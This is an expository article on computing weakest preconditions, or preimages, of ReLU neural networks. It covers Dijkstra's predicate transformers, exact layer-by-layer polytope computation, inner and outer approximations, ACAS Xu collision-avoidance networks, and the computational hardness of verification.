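# Weakest Preconditions of ReLU Networks: How They Are Computed and What They Guarantee

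## Weakest preconditions and ReLU networks

The weakest precondition of a neural network, relative to a condition on its output, is the set of all inputs for which the output meets that condition. For example, if a network gives steering advice to an aircraft and the condition is that the advice be a hard right turn, the weakest precondition contains exactly the situations in which the network advises a hard right turn. The concept comes from the study of ordinary computer programs in the 1970s, where researchers used it to prove that a program meets its specification. It is useful for networks because a trained network consists of thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them where the network behaves well.

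### Preconditions of programs

A postcondition is a condition that the result of a program must satisfy, and a precondition for it is a condition on the starting values that guarantees such a result. Tony Hoare built a logic of programs on these pairs in 1969. His preconditions were sufficient to rule out wrong results, but the program might still run forever. In *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, Dijkstra (1975) sought conditions that were necessary as well as sufficient, and that guaranteed termination. He wrote wp(S, R) for the weakest condition on the initial state under which the program S is certain to finish and leave R true. A weaker condition excludes fewer states, so the weakest precondition describes the largest set of starting states that guarantees this outcome.

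Take a program of two lines:

```
z := 2x − 6
y := max(0, z)
```

Let the postcondition be y ≤ 4. Dijkstra's rule for an assignment is to replace every occurrence of the variable in the postcondition with the assigned expression. For two statements in sequence, we apply the rule to the last statement first and use the result as the postcondition for the one before. In the second line, replacing y with max(0, z) gives max(0, z) ≤ 4, which is true exactly when z ≤ 4. In the first line, replacing z with 2x − 6 gives 2x − 6 ≤ 4, so the weakest precondition is x ≤ 5. The condition 0 ≤ x ≤ 3 is also a precondition, but it is stricter than necessary. The condition x ≤ 7 is not a precondition, since x = 7 gives y = 8.

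For a fixed program, wp assigns a precondition to every postcondition, and for that reason Dijkstra called it a predicate transformer. He held that anyone who knows this transformer knows the meaning of the program well enough. It obeys four laws:

- No starting state guarantees a condition that is never true.
- If P implies Q, then wp(S, P) implies wp(S, Q).
- The states that guarantee "P and Q" are those that guarantee P and also guarantee Q.
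- If the program is deterministic, the states that guarantee "P or Q" are those that guarantee P together with those that guarantee Q.

The last law can fail without its restriction. For example, if a program tosses a coin and sets y to 0 or 1, every starting state guarantees "y = 0 or y = 1", but no starting state guarantees which of the two will hold.

If a program is deterministic and always terminates, the weakest precondition of "not R" is the complement of the weakest precondition of R. Every starting state guarantees "R or not R", so by the fourth law each state guarantees R or guarantees "not R", and by the first and third laws no state guarantees both. The coin-tossing program breaks this rule, and much of what follows depends on networks satisfying it.

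### Networks as programs

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a fixed sequence of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the values of the previous layer by its weights, adds a constant (its bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), the "rectified linear unit", which leaves a positive sum alone and replaces a negative one by 0. With x as the input, written h₀, and k hidden layers, the computation is

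hᵢ = max(0, Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, k, and then f(x) = Wₖ₊₁hₖ + bₖ₊₁,

where each W is a table of weights, each b a list of biases, and max acts on every entry separately. The output layer usually has no ReLU.

The two-line program above is a network of this kind with a single neuron. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, writes out a slightly larger one, with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and two outputs. It has ten assignments, of which six compute weighted sums and four reset a value to 0 if it is negative. The program has no loops, so it always terminates, and no random choices, so the same input always gives the same output. Some networks use randomness in training, for instance by dropping neurons at random, but Matoba and Fleuret point out in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision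 Avoidance Systems* that this step plays no part once the network is in use.

With termination and determinism settled, Dijkstra's definition loses most of its machinery. An input x guarantees the postcondition if and only if the one output f(x) satisfies it. Write Y for the set of outputs that satisfy the postcondition and X for the set of inputs under consideration. Then

wp(f, Y) = {x in X : f(x) in Y}.

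*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) uses this definition. Mathematicians call this set the preimage of Y, restricted to X, and much of the literature uses that name. It exists even when f has no inverse, for example because many inputs share one output.

The domain X excludes meaningless inputs, for which no guarantee is needed. Sotoudeh and Thakur imagine a network that predicts cancer from a patient's age and the percentage of close relatives who died of the disease. The network would also produce a prediction for a patient who is 1,000 years old and has lost 110 per cent of close relatives to cancer.

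Dijkstra's backward rule for sequences also applies to networks, with layers in place of statements. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (2024) uses it to derive a condition on the input data by recursion from the last layer to the first.

### Activation patterns, linear regions and polytopes

A ReLU neuron is on for a given input if its weighted sum is at least 0, and off otherwise. The activation pattern of an input records which neurons in the network are on and which are off. All inputs with the same pattern together form a linear region. Within a region, the network's output is a single affine function of the input (a linear function plus a constant), because each neuron that is on passes its sum along unchanged and each neuron that is off contributes 0. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*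 (2025) notes that the weighted sum inside every neuron is also affine in the input once the pattern is fixed. The condition that a neuron is on or off is then a linear inequality in the input x, and a linear region is the set of inputs that satisfy a finite list of such inequalities.

Such a region is a polytope, the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities. Some writers use the word only for bounded regions, but here it includes unbounded ones. Postconditions are usually polytopes too, in the output space.

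A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show all of this:

f(x) = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, −x − 1), with X the interval from −5 to 5.

The two neurons produce only three of the four possible on/off patterns, because the first is on when x ≥ 1, the second is on when x ≤ −1, and no x satisfies both conditions. The output is x − 1 for x ≥ 1, 0 between −1 and 1, and −x − 1 for x ≤ −1. If the output must be at least 2, the first region contributes the inputs from 3 to 5, the last contributes those from −5 to −3, and the middle region contributes none. The weakest precondition is thus two separate intervals, although the postcondition is a single inequality. In general, the weakest precondition of a polytope is a finite union of polytopes, often with gaps between them.

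### ACAS Xu

Much of the work on this subject uses the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as its test case. The system's designers computed its advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a worrying amount for certified avionics. An array of 45 ReLU networks can replace it in under 3 megabytes, with one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

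Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, so the condition "the advisory is strong right" consists of four linear inequalities, each requiring the strong right score to be lower than one of the other scores.

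The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, 300 in all. Secondary accounts sometimes get this wrong. For example, Wong's (2022) teaching notes in *Verification* list 300 neurons per layer, which would make 1,800.

These networks are tiny by current standards, but researchers still use them. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists 186 ACAS Xu problems: four properties checked on all 45 networks, and six more checked on one network each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) also includes problems from the set.

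A precondition computed for these networks describes the networks, which are not faithful copies of the table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with the original entries. The networks agreed with the table on 92 to 99 per cent of states where it has "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it calls for a manoeuvre. An exact weakest precondition for "strong right" would show where a network outputs that advisory, including where it should not.

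### Verification asks a narrower question

Most work on proving properties of networks starts from a chosen set P of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and checks whether the network f maps every input in P into Y. This amounts to checking whether P lies inside wp(f, Y), without computing wp(f, Y) itself.

Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, searches for an input in P whose output falls outside Y. If there is none, the property holds. If there is one, the solver returns it as a counterexample. One of their ACAS Xu properties states that the network advises strong right when the intruder is near and approaching from the left, and they proved this for the network they tested. Another states that when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the network outputs either clear of conflict or weak left again. Reluplex found an input that violates this property.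 A verification method is sound if its positive answers are always true, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer.

Matoba and Fleuret describe preimages as a generalization of verification. Verification takes a network, an input set and an output set, and returns yes or no. Computing a preimage takes only the network and the output set, and returns a set of inputs. Once wp(f, Y) is computed, one can test any number of candidate sets P against it without using the network again.

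Going the other way is much harder. Suppose that, in the small example above, someone asks whether all inputs from 2 to 5 give an output of at least 2. They do not, since x = 2 gives 1. That answer doesn't show that the failures stop at x = 3, or that there is a second good interval on the negative side.

Katz and colleagues used repeated queries to test robustness, the property that small changes to an input leave the advisory unchanged. They tried five sizes of change on each of five inputs, and for one input they could place the largest safe change between 0.025 and 0.05. This is useful, but it measures a box centred on a chosen point, and the region where the advisory stays the same need not be box-shaped. In *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) found that describing the input set can still give useful quantitative information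 in cases where standard verifiers fail to prove robustness.

The more informative answer requires more computation. Exact preimages are infeasible to compute for networks with many inputs, so practical methods approximate them.

### Inner and outer approximations

An approximation can err in two directions, and the direction determines what can be concluded from it. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, write the two cases as implications. For an inner approximation I, if x is in I then f(x) is in Y, so membership in I is sufficient for a good output. For an outer approximation O, if f(x) is in Y then x is in O, so membership in O is only necessary. Many papers call these under-approximations and over-approximations.

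In the small example, the exact answer was −5 to −3 together with 3 to 5. Let I be the interval from 3.5 to 5, and let O consist of −5 to −2.5 and 2.5 to 5. The output for 4 is certainly good because 4 is in I, and the output for 0 is certainly bad because 0 is outside O. The inputs 3.2 and 2.7 are both in O but outside I, so the two sets don't determine whether their outputs are good. In fact, 3.2 gives 2.2, which is good, while 2.7 gives 1.7, which is bad. Treating O as a guarantee would therefore mean wrongly accepting 2.7.

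A safety argument needs a sufficient condition, and an outer approximation of the bad inputs provides one. Let B be the set of inputs in X whose outputs violate the postcondition. Because the network is deterministic and always terminates, B is exactly X with wp(f, Y) removed. If a set O contains all of B, then every input in X outside O satisfies the postcondition. The complement of O in X is therefore an inner approximation of the good inputs. In the example, the bad inputs lie strictly between −3 and 3. If a method can show only that they lie between −3.2 and 3.2, it still proves that every input in X beyond those limits is safe.

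When the postcondition consists of several inequalities, the bad outputs form a union of polytopes. For example, "Strong right has the lowest score" fails if any of the four other advisories scores as low or lower, which gives four polytopes. By Dijkstra's fourth law, one can treat the four separately, find an outer approximation for each, take their union, and then take its complement.

An approximation can be valid without being useful. Sotoudeh and Thakur observe that the empty set is a valid precondition for every network, since it contains no input that could violate the postcondition, but they call it "not particularly useful". Similarly, the whole domain X is a valid outer approximation for every network, but it rules out no inputs.

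An empty inner approximation is also ambiguous. It may mean that the method was too coarse or that no input satisfies the postcondition. In the example, no input in X would satisfy a postcondition requiring an output of 5, because the largest output on X is 4. An outer approximation can distinguish these cases, because if it is also empty, no input satisfies the postcondition.

An inner approximation therefore needs a measure of size as well as a proof of validity. The usual measure is coverage, the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the exact weakest precondition. The interval from 3.5 to 5 has a coverage of 1.5/4, or 37.5 per cent, while the set obtained from the complement has 90 per cent. Volume gives every input equal weight, but inputs are seldom equally important in operation. An inner approximation might cover nine tenths of the good inputs and miss the tenth in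 which most real encounters take place. Björklund and colleagues therefore let the user supply a probability distribution over the inputs, so that each region is weighted by its probability.

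## Exact computation, layer by layer

A ReLU network is a chain of simple functions, each with an explicit formula for the preimage of a polytope. One can therefore compute an exact weakest precondition by applying the last layer's formula to the postcondition, passing the result to the layer before, and continuing back to the input. Matoba and Fleuret described this procedure in 2020. It uses two general facts about preimages and one rule for each type of layer.

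### Compositions and unions

The first fact is Dijkstra's rule for statements in sequence, written in the notation of sets. If layer f₁ feeds layer f₂ and S is the set of acceptable outputs, then f₂(f₁(x)) lies in S exactly when f₁(x) lies in f₂⁻¹(S), the preimage of S under f₂. Hence

(f₂ ∘ f₁)⁻¹(S) = f₁⁻¹(f₂⁻¹(S)).

Repeating the argument covers any number of layers.

The second fact is Dijkstra's fourth law, which applies because a network is deterministic. In terms of sets, the preimage of a union is the union of the preimages:

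f⁻¹(S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_N) = f⁻¹(S₁) ∪ … ∪ f⁻¹(S_N).

A procedure that can handle one polytope can therefore handle any finite list of them, one at a time.

By the third law, the preimage of an intersection is the intersection of the preimages. The corresponding rule fails for images, the sets of outputs a function produces from given inputs. The sets {−1} and {−2} have no element in common, but ReLU maps both to {0}. Going backwards, one can always split a condition into parts, treat each part separately and recombine the answers without loss.

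### Affine layers

An affine layer computes Wx + a, where W is its table of weights and a its list of biases. Let the target be the polytope {y : Ay ≤ b}, in which each row of A and b stands for one inequality. Substituting Wx + a for y gives the preimage:

{x : A(Wx + a) ≤ b} = {x : (AW)x ≤ b − Aa}.

The result is again a polytope, with as many inequalities as before. W need not be square or invertible. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) gives the example of a layer that maps two inputs to one number, −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ + 2. If this number must lie between 2 and 3, the preimage is the set of points with 0 ≤ −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ ≤ 1, an infinite band across the plane.

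Some of the new inequalities may be redundant, and some may contradict each other, in which case the preimage is empty. Linear programming, the standard method for optimizing a linear quantity under linear inequalities, detects both cases.

Lists of inequalities suit the backward procedure because it has to intersect polytopes but never has to map them forwards. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that intersecting two polytopes in this form only requires joining their lists, whereas mapping a polytope forwards through an affine function is usually easier from a list of its corners.

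### ReLU layers

A ReLU layer, acting on a list z of n weighted sums, becomes affine once we specify which of them are negative. Let ν be a list of n zeros and ones, with 1 for each neuron that is on, and let D be the square matrix with ν on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For every z with this sign pattern, ReLU(z) = Dz. The condition A·ReLU(z) ≤ b then becomes ADz ≤ b, and the inequalities that describe the sign pattern complete the polytope:

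The preimage of the polyhedron {h : Ah ≤ b} under an n-dimensional ReLU is the union, over all 2ⁿ activation patterns ν ∈ {0, 1}ⁿ, of the polyhedra {z : ADz ≤ b, with zᵢ ≥ 0 where νᵢ = 1 and zᵢ ≤ 0 where νᵢ = 0}, where D is the diagonal matrix with entries νᵢ.

Multiplying A by D zeroes the columns of inactive neurons, so their sums appear only in the sign conditions and not in the original inequalities. Neighbouring polytopes share the boundary where some zᵢ is exactly 0, which is harmless because ReLU gives 0 there under either pattern.

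Forets and Schilling continue their example by treating the band as a condition on the outputs of a two-neuron ReLU layer, 0 ≤ −0.46h₁ + 0.32h₂ ≤ 1. The four patterns give very different pieces:

- With both neurons on, the band keeps its form, restricted to z₁ ≥ 0. The other sign condition, z₂ ≥ 0, is redundant because the band already implies it.
- With only the second on, the condition shrinks to 0 ≤ 0.32z₂ ≤ 1, so z₂ runs from 0 to 3.125 and z₁ is any number up to 0.
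- With only the first on, the condition is 0 ≤ −0.46z₁ ≤ 1, which no positive z₁ satisfies. Apart from the boundary point z₁ = 0, which the last pattern also covers, this piece is empty.
- With both off, the layer's output is (0, 0). This point meets the condition, so the entire quadrant z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 belongs to the preimage.

The all-off pattern needs only one test. If the zero vector satisfies the target condition, the preimage contains the whole region where every sum is negative. Otherwise, it contains none of that region.

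### The whole procedure

For a complete network, the steps are as follows.

1. Write the network as an alternation of affine maps and ReLU layers.
2. Write the postcondition as a list of one or more polytopes in the output space.
3. Take the last layer and apply its rule to every polytope in the list. Collect all the resulting polytopes in a new list, leaving out the empty ones.
4. Do the same for the layer before, and continue until the list describes a set of inputs.
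5. Add the inequalities of the domain X to every polytope that remains.

Empty polytopes add nothing to a union, so discarding them is optional, but it matters in practice because each ReLU layer can turn one polytope into as many as 2ⁿ. Some useless work remains, because a nonempty polytope in the middle of the network may contain only values that the earlier layers never produce. Such a polytope becomes empty only when the computation reaches those earlier layers. In one of the networks that Forets and Schilling invert, a polytope is still nonempty after the inversion of an affine layer but becomes empty at the next ReLU layer, because it contains only values that a ReLU cannot output.

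### Convolution, pooling, residual blocks and softmax

Matoba and Fleuret show that most of the other layers common in neural networks reduce to plain affine maps and ReLUs.

A convolution computes each output as a weighted sum over a small patch of the image, with the same weights for every patch. It is therefore an affine map whose matrix consists mostly of zeros and repeated entries. To apply the affine rule, one writes the image as a vector, which has 3,072 entries for a 32 by 32 image with three colour values per pixel. Average pooling, which replaces a group of values by their mean, is also linear. Batch normalization rescales each value with a mean and a variance that stay constant after training, so one can absorb it into the neighbouring weights and biases.

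Max-pooling replaces a group of values by the largest. For two values,

max(u, v) = v + max(0, u − v),

which is a ReLU plus a value carried past it. If v might be negative, two further ReLUs can carry it, since v = max(0, v) − max(0, −v). Larger groups need several rounds, in which the winners of one round meet in the next.

A residual block adds its input x to the output of its layers, computing W₂·ReLU(W₁x) + x, so it is not a simple chain of layers. For a fixed sign pattern ν, however, the block is the linear map with matrix W₂DW₁ + I, where I is the identity matrix. The preimage of {y : Ay ≤ b} is thus the union, over all patterns ν, of the sets where A(W₂DW₁ + I)x ≤ b and the entries of W₁x have the signs that ν prescribes. With one neuron, W₁ = −2 and W₂ = 1, the block computes max(0, −2x) + x = |x|. If the postcondition requires an output of at most 3, the off pattern gives the interval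 [0, 3] and the on pattern gives [−3, 0].

A classifier often ends with softmax, which turns scores s into probabilities by dividing each exp(sᵢ) by the sum of all the exponentials. Softmax is not piecewise affine, and a condition on its outputs does not in general define a polytope of scores. But the highest score still gets the highest probability, because the exponential function is increasing and all the probabilities have the same denominator. If the postcondition requires only that class i have the highest probability, one can drop the softmax and require sᵢ ≥ sⱼ for every other class j, which defines a polytope.

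For some postconditions, the softmax cannot be replaced by linear conditions on the scores. Suppose class 1 must have a probability of at least 0.9. With two classes, this is equivalent to the linear condition s₁ − s₂ ≥ ln 9, or about 2.2. With three classes, the condition is exp(s₂ − s₁) + exp(s₃ − s₁) ≤ 1/9, which has a curved boundary.

### The answer is a finite union of polytopes

These rules prove the previous section's claim that the preimage of a finite union of polytopes is also a finite union of polytopes. By the union rule, we can compute the preimage of each polytope under the last layer separately. This preimage is one polytope if the layer is affine, and a union of at most 2ⁿ polytopes if it is a ReLU layer with n neurons, so the union over all of them is still finite. By the composition rule, repeating this step through the network's finitely many layers gives the preimage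 under the whole network. If the domain X is a polytope, intersecting the result with X only adds inequalities to each polytope.

Another proof starts from the network's linear regions instead of working backwards. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states this description of the network as a theorem. Sotoudeh and Thakur compute the weakest precondition by finding the regions forwards from the input, then intersecting each region with the postcondition. If the postcondition is a polytope, each region contributes at most one polytope. Both methods produce the same set, but the regions can be reused for any number of postconditions, whereas the backward procedure has to start again for each.

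The result predates the popularity of ReLU networks. Maire (1999), in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, passed unions of polyhedra back through a network to turn its behaviour into readable rules. Holeňa (2002), in *Extraction of Logical Rules from Data by Means of Piecewise-Linear Neural Networks*, listed "the preservation of polyhedra" among the basic properties of piecewise-linear networks. Most networks then used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, which Maire's method approximated with a piecewise-affine function.

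According to Forets and Schilling, this earlier work assumed that the inputs or the neurons' values were bounded, or that the activation function could produce every real number. ReLU meets neither assumption about activations, because its outputs have no upper limit and are never negative. They describe their contribution as filling "a small technical gap" so that the method covers ReLU. Matoba and Fleuret's formula had covered ReLU three years earlier, but Forets and Schilling's 2023 paper does not cite it. Matoba and Fleuret also do not cite Maire.

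### A network with two neurons

Let the domain be the unit square, with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and let

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ + h₂.

The postcondition is y ≤ 0.5. The output layer computes y = h₁ + h₂, so the condition becomes h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5. The ReLU layer computes h₁ and h₂ from the weighted sums z₁ and z₂, and each of its four activation patterns gives one polytope in z₁ and z₂. Substituting z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 turns these polytopes into conditions on the input.

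| Pattern (h₁/h₂) | Polytope before the ReLU layer | Polytope in the unit square | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| off/off | z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ ≤ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 1/4 |
| on/off | 0 ≤ z₁ ≤ 0.5, z₂ ≤ 0 | 0 ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 3/16 |
| off/on | z₁ ≤ 0, 0 ≤ z₂ ≤ 0.5 | x₁ ≤ x₂, 1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 | 3/16 |
| on/on | z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0, z₁ + z₂ ≤ 0.5 | x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ ≤ 0.75 | 1/16 |

The areas are easy to check by hand. The lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ + x₂ = 1 are the diagonals of the square, and they cut it into four triangles of area 1/4, one for each pattern. In the left triangle both neurons are off and y is 0, so the whole triangle satisfies y ≤ 0.5. In the bottom triangle y equals x₁ − x₂, which exceeds 0.5 only in the corner with vertices (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.25). This corner has base 0.5 and height 0.25, so its area is 1/16 and 3/16 remains. The top triangle loses a corner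 of the same size. In the right triangle y equals 2x₁ − 1, so only the part with x₁ ≤ 0.75 qualifies, and its area is 1/16. The total is 11/16 of the square.

The four pieces form a single hexagon with corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (0.75, 0.25), (0.75, 0.75), (0.5, 1) and (0, 1). The hexagon is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. This follows from the positive output weights, which make y a convex function because it is a positively weighted sum of ReLUs. The set where a convex function stays below a limit is always convex.

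Reversing the inequality makes the set non-convex. For the postcondition y ≥ 0.5, the off/off pattern contributes nothing, on/off and off/on each contribute a corner of area 1/16, and on/on contributes the remaining area of 3/16 in the right triangle. The total area is 5/16. The points (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) are both in the set, since y = 0.5 at each, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is not, since both neurons output 0 there and y = 0. The set is still in one piece, unlike the two intervals in the previous section's example.

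No single polytope can equal such a set, because any polytope that contains both (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) also contains the bad point between them. The smallest polytope around the set is the right half of the square, and inputs with y below 0.5 make up 3/8 of that half. The strip x₁ ≥ 0.75 lies entirely inside the set and has area 1/4, so it covers 80 per cent of the set, but it misses both points.

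Sälzer (2026) proves a converse to the closure result in *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard*. For every finite union of polytopes with rational coefficients, some ReLU network outputs 0 on that union and a positive number everywhere else. The union is therefore that network's weakest precondition for "output at most 0", so a weakest precondition can have any number of gaps and holes. For each polytope, the construction adds up how far an input violates each inequality and caps the sum at 1. It then takes the minimum over all the polytopes, which is 0 exactly when the input lies in at least one. ReLUs can compute both the cap and the minimum, and the network's size grows only polynomially with the description of the union.

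### What exact preimages reveal

In a slightly deeper case, Forets and Schilling trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to approximate x²/20, using 100 samples with x between −20 and 20. The function never exceeds 20 on that range, but they computed which inputs make the network output a value between 100 and 105. The exact answer was two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. For the true function, the intervals would be −45.83 to −44.72 and 44.72 to 45.83. The network thus reproduced the parabola's two branches, but in the wrong places and without the symmetry. Finding these intervals by running the network on individual inputs would have required guessing where to look. The preimage of "output at most 0" was empty, which proves that this network's output is positive for every real input.

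Matoba and Fleuret applied the method to a collision-avoidance network of their own, much smaller than the ACAS Xu networks. It had three inputs (the two coordinates of the intruder's position and its angle of approach) and a single hidden layer of 16 neurons. It matched the lookup table's advisories about 96 per cent of the time. To draw a map for one angle, they multiplied the angle by its weights and added the result to the biases, which left a network with two inputs. They then computed the preimage of each of the five advisories. The map's boundaries are exact, whereas earlier maps came from evaluating a network on a fine grid, which leaves the points between grid points unchecked. They proposed using the exact sets to analyse whole encounters between aircraft.

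### Inverting a single output

An older line of work inverts a single output instead of a set. *The Preimage of Rectifier Network Activities* (Carlsson, Azizpour and colleagues, 2017) gives a procedure for finding every input that produces a given list of values in a layer of a ReLU network. Earlier methods used optimization to search for inputs that reproduce those values, which finds examples but not the complete set.

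In the two-neuron network, each neuron that is off replaces an equation with an inequality, which adds a dimension to the set of possible inputs. The hidden values (0.25, 0.25) come only from the input (0.75, 0.5), because both neurons are on and give two equations for two unknowns. The values (0.25, 0) come from the segment between (0.25, 0) and (0.625, 0.375), because the second neuron's sum only has to be at most 0. The values (0, 0) come from the entire left triangle.

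*The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023) describes these sets with a dual basis, a list of directions that each change the weighted sum of only one neuron. In the example, the direction (0.5, 0.5) changes only z₂. Moving backwards along this direction from (0.625, 0.375), where z₂ is 0, traces out exactly the segment above. *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) also uses a dual basis for convolutional networks.

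Inverting the final output y = 0.5 gives a broken line of three segments, from (0.5, 0) through (0.75, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75) to (0.5, 1). This fits Carlsson and colleagues' general description of such preimages as piecewise linear manifolds, possibly with several branches. The line has zero area and separates the inputs with y below 0.5 from those with y above it.

A safety condition usually allows a range of outputs, such as y ≤ 0.5. This range contains infinitely many values, so inverting them one by one would never finish. The set-based procedure also covers a single output such as y = 0.5, which is the polytope defined by y ≤ 0.5 and −y ≤ −0.5.

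## The cost of exact answers

The layer-by-layer procedure always finishes, but a ReLU layer of n neurons can split one polytope into 2ⁿ pieces. Whether a better algorithm can avoid this exponential growth depends on what we want to know about the weakest precondition: whether it contains any input, how large it is, or exactly which polytopes make it up. For the same network, one of these questions can be trivial and another infeasible to answer.

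### Finding a single input

A verifier solves the first problem, since it decides whether the weakest precondition of "the output is bad" is empty. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no fast algorithm for it is known. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in NP.

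Finding the right activation pattern is hard, but checking a solution is quick because the pattern turns the network into a single affine function. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) summarizes the usual argument, in which one guesses the pattern and the violated constraint, then solves one linear program.

A reduction from another NP-complete problem, MAX-CUT, shows where the hardness comes from. Given a set of points, some of them joined by links, MAX-CUT asks whether we can divide the points into two groups so that at least k links run between the groups. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, writes this as a network with one hidden layer. Each point i gets an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and each link gets two neurons:

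g(x) = Σ [max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ)] = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|, summed over all links.

If every input is 0 or 1, the inputs divide the points into two groups and g counts the links between them. When the other inputs are held constant, g is a convex function of each input, so it is largest when that input is 0 or 1. We can therefore move any fractional inputs to 0 or 1, one at a time, without lowering g. So the weakest precondition of g ≥ k is nonempty exactly when the points can be divided into two groups with at least k links between them.

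If three points are all linked to one another and split into two groups, two of them must share a group, so at most two links can cross between the groups. The weakest precondition of g ≥ 3 is therefore empty, and that of g ≥ 2 consists of six of the twelve edges of the unit cube. This is easy to see for three points, but a fast method that worked for every network would also solve MAX-CUT for thousands of points. The problem is thus hard even for very simple networks, as Sälzer and Lange had already shown in 2021.

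The reduction needs one input per point, so it does not show that networks with few inputs are hard to verify. They are easier, up to a point. A network with d inputs and k hidden layers of at most n neurons has at most on the order of n^(kd) linear regions. One can enumerate them all and solve a linear program in each, which takes time polynomial in n for fixed d and k. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this method is essentially optimal, and in particular that the exponent has to grow with d. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time. (In 3-SAT, one looks for true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of the form "this or this or this".) Depth also makes the problem harder, since even with a single input, it is NP-hard to decide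 whether the output is ever positive if the number of layers has no limit.

### Noise in the weights

The MAX-CUT network depends on the two neurons of each link having exactly opposite weights. Perhaps all hard networks are this delicate, and a little random noise would make them easy. The simplex method for linear programming is a precedent, since it is slow on specially constructed problems but fast on average after a small random change to them.

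Soltanalian proved that adding random noise to a network does not make exact verification efficient. In the model, an adversary picks a network, and Gaussian noise then perturbs every weight and bias. The verifier must always answer correctly, and its running time is averaged over the noise. No verifier can keep this average polynomial for every starting network unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly, which few researchers believe. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer, weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

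The proof starts from 3-SAT formulas with m clauses for which either all the clauses can hold together or at most 90 per cent can. Telling these two cases apart is still NP-hard. Soltanalian encodes a formula as a network whose largest output is one third of the maximum number of clauses that can hold together. This output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. The noise shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average. Because both amounts grow in proportion to m, the average shift stays below the margin, and the chance that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). A fast verifier for noisy networks could therefore also tell the two cases apart quickly. The proof depends on the margin growing with m. When Soltanalian kept the margin constant in simulations, the amount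 of noise that the proof's bound could tolerate fell in proportion to the size of the network.

The theorem concerns networks chosen by an adversary. It makes no prediction about trained networks, and it does not rule out fast algorithms when the number of inputs is fixed.

Networks with uncertain weights are harder to verify than networks with noisy ones. Wurm studied whether some choice of weights and input gives a bad output when each weight may take any value in a small interval, for example because of memory faults. This problem is at least as hard as any in NP, and probably harder, even if the network contains no ReLUs, because unknown weights in successive layers multiply each other and linear programming cannot handle such products. Wurm also showed that detecting a backdoor, a planted trigger that changes the network's behaviour on every input, probably cannot be done with a reasonable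 number of ordinary verification queries.

### Measuring the set and writing it down

The second problem is to measure the size of the weakest precondition. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) treat the inputs as a finite grid and ask how many of them violate a property. They prove that this counting problem is #P-complete, which places it among the hardest problems of counting solutions. Their proof uses the reduction from 3-SAT by Katz and colleagues, in which each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violating inputs also counts the satisfying assignments.

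The exact algorithm calls a verifier twice on a box of inputs, once to look for a bad input and once to look for a good one. If the box contains both, the algorithm halves it and repeats the check on each half. In a small example with two inputs and a grid of 10,201 points, it found violations at 8,951 points, or 87.7 per cent. The final boxes also show where the violations are, but the number of verifier calls grows too quickly for the algorithm to handle even moderately large networks.

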